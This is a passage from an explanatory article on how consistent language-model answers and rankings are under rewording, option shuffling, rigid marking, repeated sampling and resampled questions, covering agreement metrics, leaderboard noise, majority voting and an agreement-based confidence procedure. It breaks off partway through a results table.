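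If some rewordings turn a wrong answer into a right one, a user might ask the model to rephrase the question before answering it. Faghih and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and the share of correct answers rose for six of seven models. GPT-4.1 went from 39.4% to 41.8%. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined far fewer questions. For someone who can't check the answers, the added errors outweigh the small gain in correct answers.

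### How much would have changed anyway

Faghih and colleagues compared one answer per wording, so their figures don't show how often the answer would have changed if they had repeated the original wording. Greedy decoding reduces this variation but doesn't remove it for a model on a commercial server.

*SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) describes an NVIDIA testing system that measures how consistent a model's answers are under both repeated sampling and rewording. It asks the model the same questions with ten different prompts, five times with one prompt at a temperature of 0.7, and with the answer options in different orders. For each test, it computes how often pairs of answers agree. Nalbandyan and colleagues ran it on open models with between 7 and 405 billion parameters.

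On MATH, a set of competition problems, the highest agreement that any model reached was 69.8% across the ten prompts and 74.6% across repeated runs of one prompt. The comparison is rough because the two scores may belong to different models, but it suggests that when a tester finds 30% disagreement between prompts, the wording doesn't account for all of it.

Running each wording several times separates the effect of rewording from the variation between runs of the same wording. If two runs of the same wording agree 75% of the time and two runs of different wordings agree 70% of the time, the wording accounts for only the 5-point difference. In the table of beam answers, those figures are 100% and 17%, so the wording accounts for all the disagreement.

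The ten prompts in SCORE also differ in more than wording, since only some include an instruction to reason before answering. One prompt, which requires the model to "reply with only a single letter", lowered accuracy so much that Nalbandyan and colleagues left it out of their later analysis. They call the drop curious, but the prompt may have stopped the models from working through the problem first, in which case it changed the task. Without that prompt, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test with up to ten options per question, still varied by 1.3 to 15.2 points, depending on the model.

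Even this prompt helped on some questions. With it, Llama-3.1 70B correctly answered that William McKinley was on the $500 bill, but chose Benjamin Franklin when given another prompt.

### Option order and layout

To test the effect of option order, Nalbandyan and colleagues put the correct answer at A for every question, then at B, and so on. Depending on the order, Llama-3.1 405B could lead Llama-3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro by as little as 1 point (70.5% to 69.5%) or as much as 12 (75% to 63%). A comparison that used only one order could therefore make the larger model look barely better or much better.

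Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared seven kinds of change on models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, at temperature 0. They used three sets of multiple-choice questions with right answers and three sets of questions about opinions and values. The table gives the average share of prompt versions that yielded the most common answer:

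| Change | Questions with a right answer | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Option labels, such as numbers for letters | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Spacing, punctuation and layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Small spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |

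Answers to opinion questions were less stable under every change, and Kamal and colleagues suggest that models may treat small changes as hints about how to respond. The models also differed in which changes affected them most. A single robustness score would hide these differences, so Kamal and colleagues recommend reporting results for each kind of change separately.

They conclude that option order causes the most instability, but the low scores for shuffled options may come partly from comparing answer letters rather than the options' content. They describe converting substitute labels back to the original options but mention no such step for shuffled options. If they compared letters, a model that always chose the same content would seem to change its answer whenever that content moved to a different letter. It would score 0.25 if its choice appeared equally often in each of four positions.

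SCORE's results add to the doubt. When the options changed position, pairs of Llama-3.1 70B's answers agreed 76% of the time, even though MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question. The share of the most common answer can't be lower than pairwise agreement, so it averaged at least 76%. This doesn't settle the matter, because Kamal and colleagues may have used smaller and less stable models.

### Changing the numbers in a template

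A model may solve a problem for one set of numbers and fail for another. Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson test this with programming questions in *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*. One of their templates asks for a function that adds up the even numbers in a list from position p1 to position p2, inclusive. Setting p1 and p2 to 1 and 8 gives one question, and setting them to 100 and 200 gives another. They call all the questions from one template a neighbourhood.

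Since each version has its own correct answer, the tester can't just compare the answers with one another. Honarvar and colleagues wrote a set of tests and a reference solution for each template, and a program fills in the same numbers in these as in the question. A model's code counts as correct if it passes the tests and gives the same results as the reference solution on random inputs. Two experienced programmers checked the materials by solving one version of every template, which led Honarvar and colleagues to reword ten questions and correct ten sets of tests.

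The study used 60 templates with 100 versions each. It ran every version five times on each of 22 models at each of two temperatures, which produced 1.32 million responses. For each neighbourhood, it reports the equivalents of pass@1, pass@5 and pass^5.

Comparing these scores shows whether failures depend on the numbers in the question or happen by chance. Suppose one model always solves 99 versions and always fails the one with 100 and 200. All three of its scores are 99%. A second model has a 1% chance of failing any run. On average, 99% of its responses are also correct, but it solves practically every version at least once and only about 95% of versions in all five runs. Repeating a single version would almost never reveal the first model's weakness.

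The best models in the study were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now old. In the median neighbourhood, they solved 98% to 99% of versions in all five runs at temperature 0. But each scored unusually low in 12 to 14 of the 60 neighbourhoods. Using temperature 0 instead of the default made some models more consistently correct but had little effect on overall accuracy.

Honarvar and colleagues argue that the versions of a template should be equally hard, so a model that solves only some of them has a gap in its reasoning. But the versions aren't all quite equally hard. One asks for all the numbers between positions 0 and 1, excluding both, so the correct answer is an empty list. A person could easily get that wrong and still understand the general problem.

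### How much of the sensitivity comes from the marking

The best-known early result on prompt sensitivity is about formatting. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, gave models prompts with a few worked examples and changed only the formatting. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 points between formats. A format that worked well for one model often didn't for another, so the researchers questioned comparing models on a single format.

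When a change in wording helps on some questions and hurts on others, the effects largely cancel in the average, so a swing of 76 points needs a cause that pushes most questions in the same direction. One possible cause is rigid marking, which rejects correct answers because they have an unexpected form. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that it accounts for much of the measured sensitivity.

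They tested seven models on six sets of questions, with 12 prompt templates for each, and marked the answers in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, without using a written answer. This can go wrong when a template asks for a reply such as "I have chosen option B", because the model is then likely to begin a sentence where the program looks for an option. In the other method, a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read the written answer and decided whether it matched the correct one.

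On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under rigid marking ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the language-model judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. On MATH, where the marking program converts expressions to a standard form before comparing them, the program's results were about as stable as the judge's.

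Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have little effect on whether answers are correct. Their evidence supports this well for averages but not for single questions. Three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each set, under all 12 templates. The 12 answers were either all right or all wrong for 86% of ARC-Challenge questions, but for only 68% of MATH problems and 52% of questions from GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test that Meincke and colleagues used. These figures overstate how often the answer stayed the same, because different wrong answers were all marked wrong. Not every change was due to wording, since the MATH templates also contained different worked examples.

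Sclar and colleagues' result is the most vulnerable to this objection. Hua and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, a smaller relative of LLaMA-2-13B, and the standard deviation of its scores fell from 14.1 to 1.8 points when a language model did the marking. They did not rerun Sclar and colleagues' experiment, but the marking may well have caused a large part of the 76-point difference.

The objection also applies to part of the Wharton study. When Meincke and colleagues removed the instruction to answer in a fixed format, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right in all 100 runs fell by 8.6 percentage points, while the share it got right in a majority of runs fell by only 1.5. Occasional failures to extract the answer could cause this difference. At a failure rate of 1%, a question that the model always got right would miss the 100-run standard 63% of the time. Such failures are a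 harder way to explain the gaps between "Please" and "I order", because extraction would have to fail on some questions with one phrase and on different questions with the other.

SCORE is partly exposed to errors from rigid marking because it extracts a letter from each multiple-choice answer. Its MATH results are safer because it compares expressions by mathematical value. Faghih and colleagues had four language models mark the factual answers and accepted a verdict only if at least three agreed, so rigid marking can't explain the changes they found on TruthfulQA. Honarvar and colleagues ran the code, so a correct program passes their tests however the model writes it.

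## Comparing rankings from run to run

Some technical questions call for a ranking instead of a single answer. An engineer with a vibrating pump might ask a model to list the likely faults in order, and a chemist might ask which candidate materials to test first. Testers also rank several models or prompts by their scores on the same questions. Repeating the runs can change either kind of ranking. A change in the model's list of faults means that its judgment varies, but two models may swap places in a tester's table simply because their scores were close.

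### Measuring how far two lists agree

Suppose a model ranks five possible faults in the pump, A to E. One run gives ABCDE and the next gives BACDE. *Kendall's tau* compares the order of every pair of items in the two lists. For $n$ items, if $s$ pairs have the same order in both lists and $o$ pairs have opposite orders,

$$\tau = \frac{s - o}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Five items form ten pairs. Only A and B change order here, so tau is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. Identical lists score 1, reversed lists score −1 and unrelated lists average 0.

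The two runs rank different faults as most likely, even though a tau of 0.8 suggests strong agreement. If the engineer has time to check only one fault, only the swap between A and B matters. *First-place agreement* measures this as the share of pairs of runs that rank the same item first.

An engineer with time to check three faults would care about which items are in the top three. The *Jaccard index* compares two top-k sets by dividing the number of items in both by the number in at least one. If two top-three sets share two items, they contain four different items in total, so the index is 2/4, or 0.5.

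| Second list, compared with ABCDE | Tau | Same first place | Jaccard index of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| BACDE | 0.8 | No | 1.0 |
| ABDCE | 0.8 | Yes | 0.5 |
| ABCED | 0.8 | Yes | 1.0 |
| BCDEA | 0.2 | No | 0.5 |

*Kendall's W* summarises the agreement among many lists. Add up the positions that each item receives across $m$ lists, and let $S$ be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their mean. Then

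$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

For the three lists ABCDE, BACDE and ABCED, the totals are 4, 5, 9, 13 and 14, with a mean of 9, so S is 82 and W is 0.91. Identical lists have a W of 1. Unrelated lists have an average W of 1/m for m lists, which is 0.5 for two lists and 0.01 for a hundred, so a W from two runs is not comparable with one from a hundred. With many lists, W is nearly equal to the average Spearman correlation between pairs of lists, which is the correlation between the positions in one list and those in the other.

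### When the model produces the ranking

In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) used three small models to rank who should get scarce help first. The cases were people who needed housing in St. Louis and patients in an emergency department. The researchers showed each model two cases at a time, asked which should come first, and used a program to combine the answers into a ranking.

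Answers to such questions can contradict one another within a single run. If a model puts A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, no ranking can satisfy all three answers. The *coefficient of consistency*, which the statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith introduced in 1940, counts these loops. If $T$ is the number of loops and $T_{\max}$ is the largest number possible,

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}$$

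Five items can form at most five loops, so a run with one loop scores 0.8. With a long list, a model that chose by coin flip would score about 0.

A model can do well on this coefficient and badly on tau, or the reverse. If it picked a random order before each run and answered every question according to that order, it would never contradict itself within a run, but its rankings would be unrelated from run to run. The program would produce the same ranking every time if the model gave the same contradictory answers in every run.

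Pokharel and colleagues found that the models they tested did differ in this way. They used three groups of people who needed housing and one of emergency patients, and no model came first on both measures:

| Model | Consistency within a run | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | Best on all four groups | Middle on two, worst on two |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Middle on one, worst on three | Best on all four groups |
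| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | Middle on three, worst on one | Middle on two, worst on two |

Contradictory answers need not change a ranking much if the program has enough comparisons. The group of young people had 561 members, and each run covered 40% of the possible pairs. Each person therefore took part in about 224 comparisons, so a few contradictory answers would hardly change anyone's position.

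Each run used a different random selection of pairs, so the tau figures reflect the choice of pairs as well as changes in the models' judgments. In a simulation with 30 items, Pokharel and colleagues varied which pairs each run included. The average tau between runs was about 0.55 when each run included 20% of the pairs, and 1 when each included all of them. A model could therefore have a low tau even if its answers never changed.

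Pokharel and colleagues suggest starting with a sample of about 30 cases, comparing every pair and computing the coefficient of consistency. If the coefficient is high but the rankings differ between runs, more comparisons should help. If it is low, they say, more data will not remove the contradictions. But Qwen's results show that a model with many contradictions can still produce fairly repeatable rankings. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure detects a bias that the model applies consistently.

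In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) asked six open models to rank the variables in a survey by how well they would predict people's answers to another question in it. They used four surveys, with 207 to 582 variables each, and 20 target questions per survey. They repeated each task 100 times, or 30 times for the two largest models.

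In one version of the task, the model rated each variable from 0 to 100 in a separate prompt, and the researchers sorted the variables by rating. The rankings from different runs agreed only weakly to moderately, with an average W between 0.25 and 0.5 depending on the model. The order of the variables can't explain this, since each prompt contained only one. But many of the variables probably had little to do with the target question, and changes in their order also lower W.

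W was higher for the US General Social Survey, which has the fewest variables. Fröhling and colleagues suggest that a shorter list makes a high W easier to reach. But unrelated rankings have the same average W whatever their length, so W may be higher here because the variables in this survey differ more clearly in importance.

In the other version, the model saw all the variables at once and picked the five most important, which shows the top of the ranking more clearly. For the smallest model in each family, even the variable picked most often appeared in only about 15% of runs, averaged over the target questions. For Llama-3.3 70B, it appeared in 57%. Because the researchers shuffled the list before each run, these figures reflect both random sampling and the order of the variables.

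Combining the runs did not produce a good choice of variables. When Fröhling and colleagues used the variables a model had picked most often, its predictions matched the real survey answers less well than when they used the variables with the highest correlations in the survey data.

### Choosing the best of twenty prompts

Developers often try several prompts on a sample of questions and keep the one with the highest score. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined how often a different sample would lead to the same choice. They wrote 20 prompts for the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and 20 for MMLU, a general-knowledge test. They ranked the prompts on five random subsets of the questions, using three small open models with greedy decoding. Because greedy decoding does not draw tokens at random, the differences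 between rankings come from the questions.

These are the results for subsets of 200 questions:

| Model and test | Average tau | Pairs of subsets with the same winner | Different winners on five subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini, GSM8K | 0.77 | 20% | 3 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 0.72 | 20% | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 0.70 | 10% | 4 |
| Phi-3 mini, MMLU | 0.68 | 30% | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.53 | 30% | 3 |
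| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 0.46 | 0% | 5 |

A tau of 0.77 means about 88% of the pairs of prompts kept their order, but only two of the ten pairs of subsets had the same winner. Across all the models, tests and subset sizes, pairs of subsets had the same winner 19% of the time on average, compared with 5% if winners were picked at random from 20 prompts.

Du and colleagues say that rankings were more stable on MMLU than on GSM8K, but their figures show this only for Qwen2.5. For the other two models, rankings on GSM8K were more stable at every subset size.

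The top-ranked prompt changes from run to run, but it comes from a group of good prompts with similar scores, and the bad prompts reliably rank near the bottom. A developer who just wants a good prompt therefore loses little by picking any prompt in that group. It is harder for a researcher to justify claiming that one wording works best, because the next sample will probably favor another.

To make the choice more robust, Du and colleagues tried a rule that penalises prompts with variable scores. For a prompt with an average score $\bar{s}$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ over $K$ subsets, the rule computes

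$$\bar{s} - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{K}}$$

and picks the prompt with the highest result. They chose a prompt using four subsets and tested it on the fifth, rotating until each subset had served as the test. Compared with simply choosing the highest average, the rule did better in six of 18 settings, the same in eight and worse in four.

That is weaker than their claim that the rule consistently improved or matched the results on GSM8K. The rule did worse there in two of nine settings. The largest gain was 8.4 points, for Qwen2.5 with 50 questions, but accuracy in that setting had a standard deviation of about 13 points between subsets. The average gain over the other 17 settings is almost exactly zero.

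### Why models with close scores swap places

Two models are more likely to swap places when the gap between their scores is small compared with how much those scores vary from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems to fix. It tested each model with two *scaffolds*, the programs that let the model read files and run commands, and at two temperatures. Each of the 12 combinations had ten runs, for 60,000 attempts in total.

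With one scaffold, at the usual temperatures, Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% and DeepSWE-preview 31.4%. No plausible rerun would reverse that order. With the other scaffold, Devstral-2 averaged 34.9% and DeepSWE-preview 34.4%. Individual runs ranged from 32.2% to 37.0% for Devstral-2 and from 31.6% to 37.0% for DeepSWE-preview, so comparing a single run of each could put either model first.

In those close results, each model's score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the difference between one run of each would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. If the true gap is half a point, DeepSWE-preview would still come out ahead in about 41% of single-run comparisons. Averaging ten runs of each model would only reduce that to about 23%.

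Across the 12 combinations, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and Bjarnason and colleagues warn that a reported improvement of 2 to 3 points may be noise. The warning holds even though two single runs usually differ by less than the full range over ten. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a system would beat an identical copy by at least 2 points in about 17% of comparisons and by at least 3 points in about 8%.

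Scores on small tests vary more from run to run. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so one answer changes the score by 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small open models 20 times on mathematics tests and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is hard to believe, because even a model with a 50% chance on each of the 30 problems would have a standard deviation of only 9 points. The 15 may be the gap between the best and worst runs. But a standard deviation of 5 points is enough to reorder models that score within a few points of each other. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs.

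A single run can still get most of the order right. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) gave 20 reasoning models four olympiad-style tests of 30 problems each, with 80 runs per problem. They ranked the models from one run at a time and compared each ranking with the ranking by average score over all 80 runs. Depending on the test, the best ranking method reached an average tau of 0.78 to 0.86. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so a tau of 0.78 puts about 21 pairs in the wrong order. When they pooled the four tests, ranking by accuracy reached 0.87, or about 13 wrong pairs.

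The system that is best on average may not rank first in every run. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each system 30 times on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The best model, o4-mini, beat its nearest rival in 88% of head-to-head comparisons between runs. The best method of organising the reasoning beat its nearest rival in only 77%. A tester who ran those two methods once each would therefore pick the weaker one almost a quarter of the time.

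Models can also swap ranks when the tester scores the same answers by pass^5 instead of pass@1, as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on Zhou and colleagues' programming problems.

### When the questions change

Repeated runs on the same questions do not show how much a ranking depends on the choice of questions. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues studied this in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), using the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, which then listed 173 systems, with two tied for first at 79.2%. They drew 268 tasks at random from the benchmark's 500, allowing repeats, and ranked all the systems on them. They did this 5,000 times.

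The two leaders came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third system did so in 26.4%. The middle 80% of each leader's positions ran from first to sixth. The top thirteen systems had overlapping ranges, so the test could not put them in order. The smaller draws make the ranking look somewhat less stable than a new set of 500 tasks would, but the two leaders were already tied.

The winner's score is also likely to be too high. When several systems are about equally good, the one that comes first usually got favorable questions by chance. Xu and colleagues estimate that this inflated the leaders' scores by 0.9 points. In 2025, the top score on the leaderboard rose 13 times, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

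A ranking that stays the same in every rerun can still be uncertain if the reruns all use the same prompts. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) compared ten models on open-ended prompts and repeated only the judging, using four language models as judges, two of which were also among the ten. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the leading groups stayed the same in all ten repetitions, although some models in the middle swapped places. But when Ayyagari also resampled the prompts, four to six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small to distinguish from noise. Most of that uncertainty came from the prompts, so even a perfectly consistent judge would not have removed it.

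The choice of judge also mattered. With two versions of Claude Sonnet as judges, the top three or top five differed in about half of the pairs of repetitions.

Rankings can also change when models are tested on new versions of the same questions. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) ranks models on several versions of each mathematics question. Four of the top ten models still changed rank when the number of versions rose from three to five, but increasing it from five to ten made little further difference.

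### What to report instead of one list

A single ranking gives every difference in position the same weight. A table of how often each item ranks first shows which differences persist across runs. For example, ten runs of the pump question might give ABCDE five times, BACDE three times, and ABDCE and BACED once each.

| Fault | Runs in first place | Runs in the top three | Range of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
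| A | 6 | 10 | 1–2 |
| B | 4 | 10 | 1–2 |
| C | 0 | 9 | 3–4 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 3–5 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 4–5 |

The engineer should check A and B first, but the runs give little reason to start with one rather than the other. A ranks above B in six runs out of ten, and a split at least that uneven would occur 75% of the time if each order were equally likely. C ranks above D in nine runs, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only 2% of the time. This difference is probably larger than the noise between runs, but it isn't evidence that C is actually the more likely fault.

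A tester can report a range of plausible ranks for each model. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats the order of two models as resolved only if the confidence interval for the difference between them excludes zero. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) explains how to turn such comparisons into ranges by counting. Suppose that, of the other seven models in a table, two are clearly better than Model X, three are clearly worse and two are too close to call. Model X then ranks between third and fifth. A tester who compares many pairs needs a stricter standard for "clearly", because some large differences will appear by chance.

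Some ranks in a ranking can be more certain than others. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ranked eight open models by how reproducible their outputs were and then resampled the prompts. The bottom two models kept their ranks in 99% and 86% of the resamples. The top two each kept theirs in 68%, and the middle four in only 27% to 48%. The ranking was therefore good evidence about which model to avoid, but weaker evidence about which to choose.

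Sarkar also recommends publishing the raw output of every run and the date of the test. Within ten weeks of the test, four of the eight models were no longer available through the services Sarkar had used, so nobody can now repeat the full test.

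## How well agreement predicts correctness

Suppose eight of ten runs of the beam question give 3.33 mm. The usual argument for trusting that value has three premises:

1. The runs take different routes through the problem, because the model samples its reasoning afresh each time.
2. All correct routes lead to the same answer, because there is only one.
3. Mistakes lead to many different answers.

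If all three are true, a value that most runs share is probably right, because so many runs would rarely produce the same wrong value. This reasoning assumes that correct answers resemble one another more than wrong answers do, which researchers call the *consistency hypothesis*.

On a technical question, correct methods lead to the same answer, once a program has put the answers into a standard form. But the runs may not use different methods if the model answers without written reasoning or copies an earlier answer from memory. How much the wrong answers vary depends on the kind of mistake. Arithmetic slips produce a different wrong value almost every time, while wrongly using the formula for clamped ends always produces 0.83 mm.

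Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions ten times, and its most common answer is right on 70 questions and wrong on 30. At least eight of the ten runs agree on 60 of the 70 right answers. If the model's mistakes vary from run to run, the runs might agree this strongly on only 5 of the 30 wrong answers. An answer with strong agreement is then right 92% of the time (60 out of 65). If the model repeats its mistakes, and the runs agree strongly on 20 of the 30 wrong answers, the figure is 75% (60 out of 80), only slightly better than the 70% for all questions. A user can't tell which case applies without checking whether some of the answers are correct.

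### Majority voting

The argument became popular as a way to raise accuracy. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models solve each problem many times and took the most common final answer. They called this self-consistency, now better known as *majority voting*.

One test problem describes a 60-mile bike trip with one stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end, and asks for the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM model subtracted only the first distance and got 40. Two sampled solutions got the right answer, 25. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other calculated that the second stop was at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

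With 40 runs per problem, majority voting raised PaLM's accuracy on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the solution gave 74.1%, no better than a plain count, because those probabilities were about equal. Wang and colleagues also found that accuracy on GSM8K was higher where more runs agreed, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign of the model's uncertainty.

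Taking agreement as a sign of correctness requires a stronger assumption than voting does. Voting succeeds whenever the right answer is the most common one, even if only 30% of runs give it. For agreement to indicate correctness, strong agreement must also be less common among wrong answers than among right ones.

Voting can also lower the chance of a right answer. If a model gets a question right in 30% of runs and gives the same wrong answer in 50%, a single run has a 30% chance of being right, but a vote among many runs has almost none. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how often this happens with two small models on the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Compared with a single run, a vote among 64 lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5 7B and 65.7% for Llama-3 8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from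 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on other questions were larger than these losses.

### The consistency hypothesis as a statistical test

Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, turned the hypothesis into three statements about the answers to a question:

- Correct answers are more similar to other correct answers than wrong answers are.
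- Correct answers are more similar to one another than wrong answers are to one another.
- Correct answers are more similar to all the other answers, right or wrong, than wrong answers are.

Only the last can help a user who doesn't know which answers are correct, because it allows each answer to be scored by its similarity to all the others.

Xiao and colleagues tested the statements by sampling 30 answers to each question, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. They measured the similarity of every pair of answers, mostly with the Jaccard index of their words. For each statement, let $\mu_C$ be the average similarity for correct answers and $\mu_I$ the average for incorrect ones. They used a one-sided t-test to check whether they could reject $\mu_C \le \mu_I$ at the 5% level. A single question often provides too little data, so they also divided each dataset into groups of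 questions and reported the fraction of groups that passed the test.

The eight datasets covered question answering, summarising articles, and turning plain requests into database queries in SQL. All three statements held on average for every dataset, and the first held most strongly. But on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, about 60% of groups passed when each group had five or six questions. The hypothesis therefore describes a tendency across many questions, and testing only a handful often fails to confirm it.

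Xiao and colleagues then scored each answer by its similarity to the others and tested how well the score separated right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if the scores are random and 1 if they separate right from wrong answers perfectly.

| Task | Similarity to the other answers | Average token probability | Model's own true-or-false verdict |
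|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Database queries (Spider) | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

The results for the two question-answering tasks partly follow from how answers were scored. An answer counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer, and two answers that overlap with the same reference tend to overlap with each other. The database result avoids this problem because a query counted as correct only if it returned the right data.

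On two of the three database datasets, the hypothesis held less strongly for a model trained specifically on database queries than for one shown only a few examples. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the training made wrong answers less varied. All the models were from 2024 or earlier, so the hypothesis may hold less well for newer models with more of this training.

### An engineer's procedure for critical questions

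Jadair, in *A Risk-Informed Framework for AI Use in Critical Applications*, proposed ways for engineers to judge when they can rely on a model. Jadair, who leads an engineering team, tested the ideas in a 2026 follow-up on the forum LessWrong, *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*. A black-box procedure uses only the model's answers, not its internal workings. This one has two steps:

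1. Turn web search off and ask a simple, checkable question on the same topic. If the model declines to answer, don't use it for this topic.
2. Turn web search on, ask the real question five times in separate conversations, and see how much the answers vary.

The test question asked for the total playing time, in hours, of a sports league's 2023 season, including playoffs but not overtime. No website lists this figure, so the model has to find the number of teams and games and calculate it. Jadair worked out the true values by hand for eight leagues, from America's National Football League to Finnish women's basketball. Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5 mini and Grok 4.2 Fast each answered two sets of five identical questions per league, for a total of 320 answers in 64 sets. Another 320 questions, with search off, asked for the winning score in the final game of various seasons.

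Jadair defines the accuracy of an answer as $1 - |x - t|/t$, where $x$ is the model's answer and $t$ is the true value. The stability of a set is 1 minus the coefficient of variation of its five answers (their standard deviation divided by their mean). Across the 64 sets, a straight-line fit on stability accounted for 94% of the variation in average accuracy (R² = 0.94). R² rose to 0.995 when Jadair removed the 12 sets where the model had declined the simple question.

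The procedure works with any chatbot, takes a few minutes, and needs no answer key for the real question. Asking the model how confident it is did not help here, because stated confidence had an R² of only 0.02 with accuracy. Gemini, for example, stated 90% confidence in an answer that was almost 30% wrong. A line that Jadair fitted to the first half of the data predicted the accuracy of every later set to within 3.6 percentage points. Jadair had to turn off the chatbots' memory because it made the answers artificially consistent.

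### Why the points lie near a line

Much of the correlation follows from how accuracy and stability are defined. Suppose four of the five answers are exactly right and the fifth is too high by a fraction $d$. Average accuracy falls by $0.2d$. The standard deviation is about $0.45d$ times the true value, so stability falls by roughly $0.45d$. If $d$ is 10%, accuracy is 98% and stability is about 96%. If $d$ is 30%, accuracy is 94% and stability is about 87%. Sets of answers with one modest error therefore lie near a line on which accuracy falls by a little under half a point for each point of stability lost, and sets with no errors lie at the top of that line.

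The pattern breaks down when several answers share an error. This table shows what happens when some of the five answers are 10% too high and the rest are right:

| Answers that are 10% too high | Average accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 98% | 96% |
| 2 | 96% | 95% |
| 3 | 94% | 95% |
| 4 | 92% | 96% |
| 5 | 90% | 100% |

Stability is the same whether one of the five answers is wrong or four give the same wrong answer, and it is perfect when all five do. Stability therefore cannot detect shared errors, and a high R² between stability and correctness shows only that such errors were rare in these data.

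Jadair observed the same failure. Of the five sets farthest from the line, four were more consistent than accurate. In some of them, the model guessed the number of games instead of looking it up, and guessed too high each time. Jadair calls this a "dangerous and misleading failure mode".

Two extreme sets also influenced the fit. ChatGPT-5 mini and Grok each mistakenly gave, in one answer, the total length of National Football League games, including breaks, instead of the playing time. Those two sets were much less accurate and stable than all the others, and such outliers can raise R² sharply. A user who saw four similar answers and one far larger one would ignore the larger one and be right, even though the set's average accuracy was poor.

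The simple question removed the worst shared errors in this test, but it works only if a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. Gemini never declined a question about a season within its training period, even for leagues whose scores it got wrong, so the check removed none of its sets. A model that always guesses and repeats the same guess would pass both steps.

The second half of the data used the same eight leagues as the first. The pattern recurred, including in Grok, which was not in the first half, but this does not show that it extends to other questions. Jadair describes the work as exploratory.

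### A larger audit with weaker correlations

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students had collected for a graduate computer science course. The students sampled OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano, gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-4.1 at a temperature of 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, and the AIME mathematics competition, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each student ran every assigned question 50 times in each of two set-ups, such as a smaller and a larger model.

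For each set of 50 runs, Ding compared the modal share with whether the most common answer was right. The rank correlation between the two was positive in all 12 combinations of set-up and test, but it ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. These are some of the results:

| Model | Test | Average modal share | Most common answer right | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
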